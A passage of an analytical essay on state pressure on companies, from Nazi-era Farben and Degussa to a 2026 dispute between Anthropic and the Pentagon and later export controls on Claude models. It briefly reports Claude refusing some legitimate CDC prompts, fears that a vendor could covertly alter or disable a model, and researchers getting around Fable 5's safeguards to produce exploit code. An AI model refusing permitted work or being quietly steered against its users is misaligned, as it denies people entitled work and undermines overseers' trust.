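Hayes, a historian of Farben and of the chemical company Degussa, replied that they had described only half of a system of rewards and threats. Junkers, Brabag and the Reichswerke were exceptional cases, but other executives knew about them and adjusted their behaviour. In October 1938 Göring threatened to appoint a commissioner with power to seize parts of industry if exports didn't rise. A memorandum from that month, probably by Poensgen, warned that if the state found industry's performance unsatisfactory,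 "an expropriation will not be avoidable". A company that fears expropriation may have little real choice about signing a contract, even if it is legally free to refuse.

Executives worried even more about new competitors. When Farben was slow to expand synthetic fibre production, the regime backed five new regional companies to make the fibres. In 1940 Farben executives urged the company to join a plan to produce aluminium in Norway, because otherwise the Reichswerke might do it and take their market. Hayes thinks Farben accepted a rubber factory at Auschwitz, and the pace the state demanded, partly because it feared losing its rubber monopoly. The monopoly gave Farben bargaining power, but the state could also put pressure on the company by threatening to take it away.

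Hayes also looked at projects that companies wanted and the state blocked. In early 1939 Degussa asked to build new plants for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two of its most important products. The official in charge of chemicals, a former Farben employee, refused it building permits and materials until 1942, too late to finish either plant before the war ended. Degussa concluded that it had lost its lead in sodium to Farben. This is a single case, but it suggests that a giant could have better connections than a smaller rival even under a dictatorship.

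The state also had influence inside companies. In 1938 and 1939 the chairmen of Farben and Degussa tried to cut spending on new plants but failed, because government or military agencies backed some of their division heads. In a large company with many divisions, a state has more managers it could win over, and each may care more about expanding their division than about the company's independence. Crane describes Farben as becoming more centralised in the same years, with fewer board members and less information for those who remained. In both accounts, fewer people could stop the company from doing what the state wanted.

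Historians still debate how much the Nazi state coerced companies. Schanetzky's *Big Steel and World War II* says that various recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed, but that companies' room for manoeuvre shrank during the war, especially in occupied Europe. Many companies did terrible things without being coerced. Historians have documented 18 cases in which privately run companies sought concentration camp prisoners as workers, and only one in which the state probably forced a company to use them. A state may not need to capture a company if the company's managers expect to profit from what the state wants.

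### Whether large companies resisted less

No German company in these cases, large or small, stopped a project that the regime was determined to carry out. Large companies could get guarantees, delay and sometimes decline, which is more than Junkers managed, but their size didn't let them win an open confrontation. The loss of independent courts seems to have mattered more than market structure, because without them a telegram from Göring was a credible threat to even the biggest steelmaker.

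The evidence for comparing large and small companies is still poor, because historians know far more about the giants, which left larger archives and attracted more research. Hayes thinks Buchheim and Scherner badly misjudge big business but leaves open whether they are right about smaller companies. If they are, small companies may have had more freedom, perhaps because the state cared less about what they made. The harmonica maker Hohner and three office-machine companies in Chemnitz kept making some of their usual products between 1939 and 1942, but only by also making more and more military goods.

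The regime could create its own suppliers, so companies had less leverage when they refused to cooperate. The steel companies owned most of the industry but couldn't veto the Reichswerke, because the state had the money, land and legal power to build it without them. However, the Reichswerke didn't produce its first iron until the autumn of 1939, more than two years after Göring announced it, and until then the army depended on the companies he had threatened.

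Concentrated industry and existing cartels let Hitler bring the economy under control quickly in 1933 and early 1934. Delay could have mattered most then, while Hindenburg was still president and the army hadn't yet sworn loyalty to Hitler. This is the best support the German case gives to the argument against concentration, though it rests on Crane's judgement about what would have happened in a more competitive economy. By 1937 the regime controlled the police, the courts and raw materials, and a more fragmented steel industry would probably still have lost its ore fields.

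## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing contract terms that larger, integrated companies accepted. Because Anthropic rents most of its computing power, the case is the closest the AI industry has come to a direct test of the two arguments. Unlike the German steelmakers whom Göring threatened, Anthropic could go to court, but the judges disagreed about whether the punishment was legal.

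### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks without a human deciding to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

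In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a general policy.

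Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

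Anthropic refused on 26 February. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei offered to help another provider take over without disrupting military operations. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began removing Claude within days, while the military gave itself up to six months to remove it.

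Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly objected that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to it.

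The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defended this position in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Some of Anthropic's defenders accept much of this. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who joined a court brief on Anthropic's side, says in *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that he would probably have refused to buy Claude on those terms too. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a war that Musk considers unjust. No army could rely on such a supplier. But Patel objects that the government then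 threatened Anthropic's business with everyone else.

To justify the designation, however, the Pentagon needed to show more than an awkward contract. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, leaving the military dependent on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it delivers a finished model and can't access, alter or shut it down afterwards. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before the military uses it.

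The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral views into a future model. This is harder to rule out, because nobody can yet fully predict how a large model will behave by inspecting it. The worry had some basis, since in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. But there was no sign that Anthropic had caused the refusals on purpose. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, but it held that Anthropic, unlike those companies, couldn't be trusted.

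### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two similar laws. A company must challenge them in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2010 concern about foreign parts in military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
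| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its technology purchases more widely |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and move to another provider. In August she made a final ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law. She relied heavily on the timing. The limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.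 She also ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit was far more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial loss mattered less than the danger of a court managing how the military gets AI during an armed conflict. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that the unpredictability of AI might justify excluding a vendor the government didn't trust. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

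Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. They held that it had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), she read the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and she read its history as concerning hostile states.

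Both decisions can stand because the courts ruled on different measures. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

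WilmerHale, one of the four law firms that sued over Trump's executive orders in 2025, represents Anthropic, as the cover of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) shows.

### The companies that accepted

At first Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic had some of the holdup power of a Peruvian television channel. That power didn't last long, because OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban, and its terms were apparently open to any other developer, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic*. Google and xAI, now part of SpaceX, also reached agreements before May.

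On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

| Company | Main place in the AI stack |
| --- | --- |
| Google | Chips, cloud, models and products |
| Amazon | Chips, cloud and some models |
| Microsoft | Cloud, products and some models |
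| SpaceX | Data centres and models |
| Nvidia | Chips |
| Oracle | Cloud |
| OpenAI | Models and products, mostly on rented hardware |
| Reflection | Start-up that makes open models |

The list includes the industry's most integrated company, its dominant chipmaker, an independent developer much like Anthropic, and a start-up. Neither size nor integration predicted who would accept. These companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but most might have signed anyway because they had long sold to the government or wanted to.

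The companies agreed to "any lawful use", the standard that Anthropic had resisted, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Outsiders know little about any further limits. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials didn't disclose what the contracts were worth or which models would run first.

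OpenAI's terms are disputed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised to uphold the same safety principles as Anthropic, and the company said a technical "safety layer" would enforce them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". An OpenAI researcher took a middle position in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He wrote that the contract's wording mattered less than whether the company could build effective safeguards and monitoring, and he called the possible designation of Anthropic "terrible".

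The public can't yet tell whether those safeguards prevent mass surveillance. If they do, the Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI much of what it wouldn't accept from Anthropic. If they don't, it got everything it wanted by changing supplier. A presidential memorandum in June made such safeguards harder to enforce because, as Constantin reports, it required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on.

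### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its model from being sold for the two uses it objected to, but the Pentagon needed only one supplier that would accept "any lawful use" and soon had eight.

Changing suppliers still took time. In September, nearly seven months after Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month. A company's refusal can therefore delay a state that already depends on it, even when substitutes exist. The delay could matter if a legislature or a court used the time to act.

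The government also kept turning to Anthropic for things it did better than its rivals. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, its new model, to find and fix security weaknesses in software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The district court cites news reports from around the same time that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a security risk. This suggests that having the best model gives a company more bargaining power than size does. But Anthropic wanted the government to use Mythos for defence against hackers, so the episode doesn't show that the government would have accepted limits to get it.

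The Pentagon had made a similar substitution before, when a giant refused. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided to stop working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and Palantir built the programme's successor. Wildeford points out in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that this successor came to include Claude. So Anthropic had helped to replace Google years before OpenAI and others replaced Anthropic. Google's size didn't make its refusal more effective, and by 2026 the company was supplying the military with AI again.

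### Pressure through suppliers

If Hegseth had enforced his order to contractors as written, it could have damaged Anthropic far more than cancelling its contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and rent computing power to Anthropic. If they had stopped all commercial activity with Anthropic, it would have had great difficulty training new models or even running Claude for existing customers. Only a company that rents its hardware can be shut down this way, so the threat supports the argument that vertical separation makes a developer easier to capture.

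The formal designation was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from military procurement but didn't stop contractors from serving Anthropic as a private customer. Patel thought Anthropic could survive this because companies like Amazon could keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but he doubted they could do so for long. If Amazon's engineers use Claude to write the software behind its cloud, a strict official might treat the whole cloud as contaminated.

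All three cloud companies signed the Pentagon's agreements in May and still had long-term computing contracts with Anthropic in October, so they kept both customers. The D.C. Circuit docket lists no brief from any of them under its own name. But four trade associations, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, filed one in support of Anthropic. These associations represent many of the largest technology companies.

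The cloud companies never had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because Lin blocked Hegseth's order after a month. They would have had strong reasons to resist the order, since they have invested in Anthropic and it has promised them so much future business. Patel thinks that technology companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and the Pentagon might well drop the Pentagon, which provides a tiny share of their revenue. A large cloud customer can therefore be safer than a small one, since a supplier could much more easily have dropped a start-up that spent a few million dollars a year.

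A government can also put pressure on a company through its suppliers less openly. Patel lists permits for the power that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and government contracts with the companies that sell Anthropic chips and computing. Officials could make dropping Anthropic an unspoken condition of any of these. Hegseth announced his order on social media, which gave Lin clear evidence to rule on, but a hint in a private meeting would leave a court with very little evidence. The government could also act against Anthropic without involving contractors, as it did in June when it made the company suspend two of its models.

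### Pressure through customers

Customers reacted faster than suppliers. Before the injunction, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for a way to stop using it. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Palantir removed Claude from the platforms it runs for the Pentagon, according to WinBuzzer.

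The September ruling renewed the pressure. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The ruling didn't require this, but a company that uses Claude in some departments has to prove that none of it reaches its military work, and changing to another model may be cheaper than tracking where Claude is used.

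The clients of the law firms that Trump targeted faced a similar choice. In both industries, having many competitors hurts a company that refuses the state, because the state can hire one of them instead, and so can any private customer who is afraid of the state.

### Who supported Anthropic

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a broad group joined briefs supporting Anthropic, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Alan Rozenshtein, who had argued in his work on "surveillance intermediaries" that large technology companies can restrain the state, also joined. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government.

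Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support, but only in their personal capacities. Their employers took over the work, and no developer joined Anthropic in refusing, much as the largest law firms had left Perkins Coie to fight alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* suggested that any American company not protesting loudly must be afraid of being next. Fear may explain some of the silence, but rivals also stood to win the contract.

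### What the dispute cost

The $200 million contract was worth very little to Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. By Foster and Arnold's measure, Anthropic could easily afford to refuse.

Anthropic had much more to lose from the wider measures. It told the district court that if they stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. It has since said the designation cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters. This could be true even though its revenue was large and growing, because nobody knows how much it would have earned without the designation. The second quarter is also a poor guide to the effects of a full ban, because Lin's injunction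 was in force throughout.

The refusal may also have brought Anthropic some business. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the best models are nearly interchangeable, so a developer's reputation matters a great deal. A reputation for standing up to the Pentagon could be worth more to Anthropic than the contract it lost. This kind of reward makes capture expensive in Besley and Prat's model, and Anthropic could earn it only because the dispute was public.

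### Whether competition protects the public

Schneier and Sanders regard Anthropic's stand as mostly "posturing". They think it hardly matters to the Pentagon which company refuses, since users prefer the best model from one leading developer to a rival's only about six times out of ten. Even if every large company refused, the Pentagon could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help, and it had already deployed dozens of them. They conclude that people who object to AI surveillance or autonomous weapons should ask for laws against them and not rely on a "corporate hero".

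Their evidence makes the models look more interchangeable than they were. A six-in-ten preference is an average over ordinary users' requests, and the Pentagon needed months to move its classified work. The government's interest in Mythos also suggests that a leading model can be well ahead on particular tasks. For some purposes, though, the state doesn't need the best model, and Patel thinks mass surveillance is one of them.

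Patel supports this with a rough calculation. He assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model examines one frame from each every ten seconds. That comes to about 3.2 million frames per camera each year, or 315 trillion in total. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units that measure what a model reads and writes) and an open model costs $0.10 per million tokens, the surveillance would cost about $31.5 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, so the same surveillance would cost about $300 million two years later.

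The figure leaves out the cost of getting the footage, much of which belongs to private owners. It still shows why a refusal by the leading companies might protect the public only briefly. Patel expects open models to match the best private ones after about twelve months, so if the three leading developers all refused to help with surveillance in 2027, a government could use an open model instead in 2028.

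Patel doubts that either market structure solves the problem. He accepts that an industry with three leading companies gives the government few companies to target. But if many companies can build capable models, he thinks the government's task is easier still, because some vendor will be willing to help. Like Schneier and Sanders, he thinks only laws and social norms can prevent mass surveillance, though he values Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish such a norm.

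This argument applies to one-is-enough demands and says much less about all-must-comply ones, which a freely available model would make harder to enforce.

Competition may also protect a company that refuses the government's demands, even if it doesn't protect the public. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if AI is as powerful as its developers believe, governments will insist on controlling it. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons, he wrote, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy that company. Patel replies that the comparison would hold only if a single company could build the technology. The Pentagon could have signed a voluntary contract with any of half a dozen competitors, so it did not need to coerce Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the only capable developer, a government would have had a much better case for using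 the Defense Production Act against it.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic despite having other suppliers. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of it. If she is right, competition removed the practical reason for coercion but not the political one. It also made the punishment easier, since the Pentagon could drive away one supplier and still get the AI it wanted.

Takshashila Institution's *Sooner or Later, Anthropic is Likely to Fall in Line* (2026) describes classified work as a lucrative and dependable market that the leading developers all want, and predicts that Anthropic will eventually accept the Pentagon's terms to compete for it. Seven months later, Anthropic was still fighting in court. The prediction probably overestimates how much this market matters to Anthropic, which earns little of its revenue there. It would be more convincing for a small developer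 with few private customers.

Anthropic has long argued for stricter government oversight of AI, which Patel thinks would give officials another way to pressure AI companies. A regulator with the power to block models that pose an "autonomy risk" could apply the term to any model that refuses a government order. The investor Marc Andreessen accused supporters of AI regulation of hypocrisy for siding with Anthropic. Wiblin, who has called for more oversight for years, rejects the charge. Someone can consistently want the state to set safety rules for all developers and oppose its punishing one of them over a contract. But the state can threaten to withhold a licence even when licensing protects the public, and Patel admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a future government couldn't abuse.

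### Whether an integrated giant would have been safer

No integrated company refused the Pentagon in 2026, so any comparison with Anthropic is hypothetical. A company like Google would probably have been safer than Anthropic after refusing, but less likely to refuse.

Google owns its hardware, so Hegseth couldn't have cut off its computing by threatening cloud providers. An order for defence contractors to stop doing business with Google would also have been much less believable than the same order about Anthropic, because contractors advertise on Google, store data in its cloud and carry Android phones. They could replace Claude within weeks or months, but they could hardly stop using everything Google sells, and many would have urged the Pentagon to withdraw the order.

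On the other hand, the government has more to threaten Google with. It has repeatedly sued Google under antitrust law, and it buys Google's cloud services and software as well as its AI models. A quarrel over two clauses in one AI contract would have put Google's other businesses at risk, and their managers would have had good reason to argue for giving way. Google refused to continue with Maven in 2018, when its employees objected and the administration didn't threaten to ruin the company. In 2026, it accepted the Pentagon's terms after seeing what the administration did to Anthropic.

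Anthropic's willingness to refuse probably owed more to its origins than to its place in the market. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Amodei told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would betray the company's purpose. OpenAI, like Anthropic, depended on rented hardware and sold mostly to private customers, yet it signed within hours. This suggests that market structure affected how much a refusal would hurt a company and how much it would achieve, but didn't decide whether any company would refuse.

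## Export controls on AI chips and models

Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer, but the Commerce Department can forbid an American company from supplying any foreigners. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used this power on the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and then on Anthropic. Chips and models are different layers of the AI stack, so these cases bear on whether a state can control the whole stack through one layer, and whether separate ownership makes that easier.

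### How export licensing works

The Export Administration Regulations list the American goods, software and technology that need a licence to be exported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company normally checks its product and destination against the published rules and applies for a licence if it needs one. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

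The bureau can also bypass the published rules by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. The government keeps these letters secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

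Companies have unusually few ways to challenge these decisions in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes agencies consult the public on new rules and lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, wrote that the same exemption in an earlier export law left licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows.

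### Nvidia and AMD agree to pay for licences

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell in China under the rules of the time. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July, soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the government promised to grant the licences. In exchange for the licences, Nvidia and AMD would each give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips in China, an arrangement that became public in August. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated that down to 15%.

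The payments were legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids the department from charging a fee to consider a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports after a shoe company sued for a refund. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to bring a similar case, but they agreed to pay.

Suppose a company could sell $10 billion of chips in China that cost $5 billion to make. It keeps $3.5 billion if it pays the 15%, and earns nothing without a licence. It might sue and win, but a court that struck down the payment couldn't easily force the department to issue licences. The company therefore gains from suing only if its chance of winning and still getting its licences is above 70%, since $3.5 billion is 70% of the $5 billion it would earn without the payment. This leaves out legal costs and any other way officials might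 retaliate.

Nvidia is a good test of Foster and Arnold's claim that revenue from private customers makes a company independent. It earned $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, about 13% of it from China and hardly any from the US government. Its revenue kept growing when it lost most of its Chinese sales, but it still bargained with the US government for export licences because they were worth billions of dollars. Large revenue lets a company survive refusing a government's terms, but refusing isn't worthwhile when the government controls something so valuable.

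Nvidia also gained a lot from the state. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The same month, Congress left out of its annual defence bill a proposal that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia had opposed the proposal. The government gained money and a say over where Nvidia's chips went, while Nvidia helped to loosen a national security policy. This falls well short of a state directing what a company builds.

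The 15% deal brought Nvidia little business. China's government discouraged its companies from buying the H20, citing security risks. Nvidia reported in August 2025 that it had shipped none under the new licences and that Washington hadn't published a regulation to put the payments into effect. For the H200, Washington found a legally safer way to collect payment. The chips are made in Taiwan and have to go through the United States for testing on their way to China, so in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on them. In February, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities of H200s, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and didn't know whether China would let them in.

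### The government's stake in Intel

Intel, which designs and manufactures chips, was much weaker than Nvidia. It was losing money and waiting for billions of dollars in government grants. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. All the money came from awards the government had already made to Intel.

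The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so its Intel shares give it less formal power than its golden share in U.S. Steel. But it can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51% of its manufacturing business. This makes it more expensive for Intel to separate manufacturing from design, so the state used part-ownership to keep the company integrated. Intel also warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made about three-quarters of its sales.

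### The order against Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend their own systems.

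Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main cloud suppliers, called administration officials about a way its researchers had found around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing them at the time, also lost access, The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

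The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis for this use at least plausible, unlike the legal basis for the Pentagon's supply chain designation, but found the facts unclear.

Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the flaw could turn the model into a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said officials had asked the company to take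 Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details.

Anthropic's technical defence is stronger than its account of the phone calls, which outsiders can't check. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. Keeping an ability away from foreigners works only if every developer complies, so that model alone could defeat the effort. If Anthropic's tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this technique from foreign hackers, though officials may have feared that other techniques would follow.

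### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

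At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. It also promised to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for official testing and research. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of work with the government.

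It is hard to tell how far these promises amount to capture. Anthropic had long wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that same month Amodei had called for Congress to create this power, with protections against political favouritism. But Anthropic made its promises after a secret letter had taken its best products off the market.

### Why Anthropic didn't sue

Anthropic had a serious legal argument against the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from everywhere. It also treated using a model as receiving an export. Export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone using Fable 5 never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make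 up the model. In 2016 the bureau said that "potential access" to technology wasn't enough to count as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't cover it.

The department could answer that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

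Instead, one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company, makes software for lawyers that runs on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership when The Next Web asked about the case. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

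Anthropic probably negotiated more for speed than from fear of court, since it was already suing the same administration over the Pentagon's designation. A new model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, and negotiation brought Fable 5 back in less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which would be difficult if investors thought the government might switch off its models at any time. Anthropic could also accept the government's request for better safeguards because it fitted the company's stated principles, unlike the Pentagon's terms.

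### OpenAI and the voluntary framework

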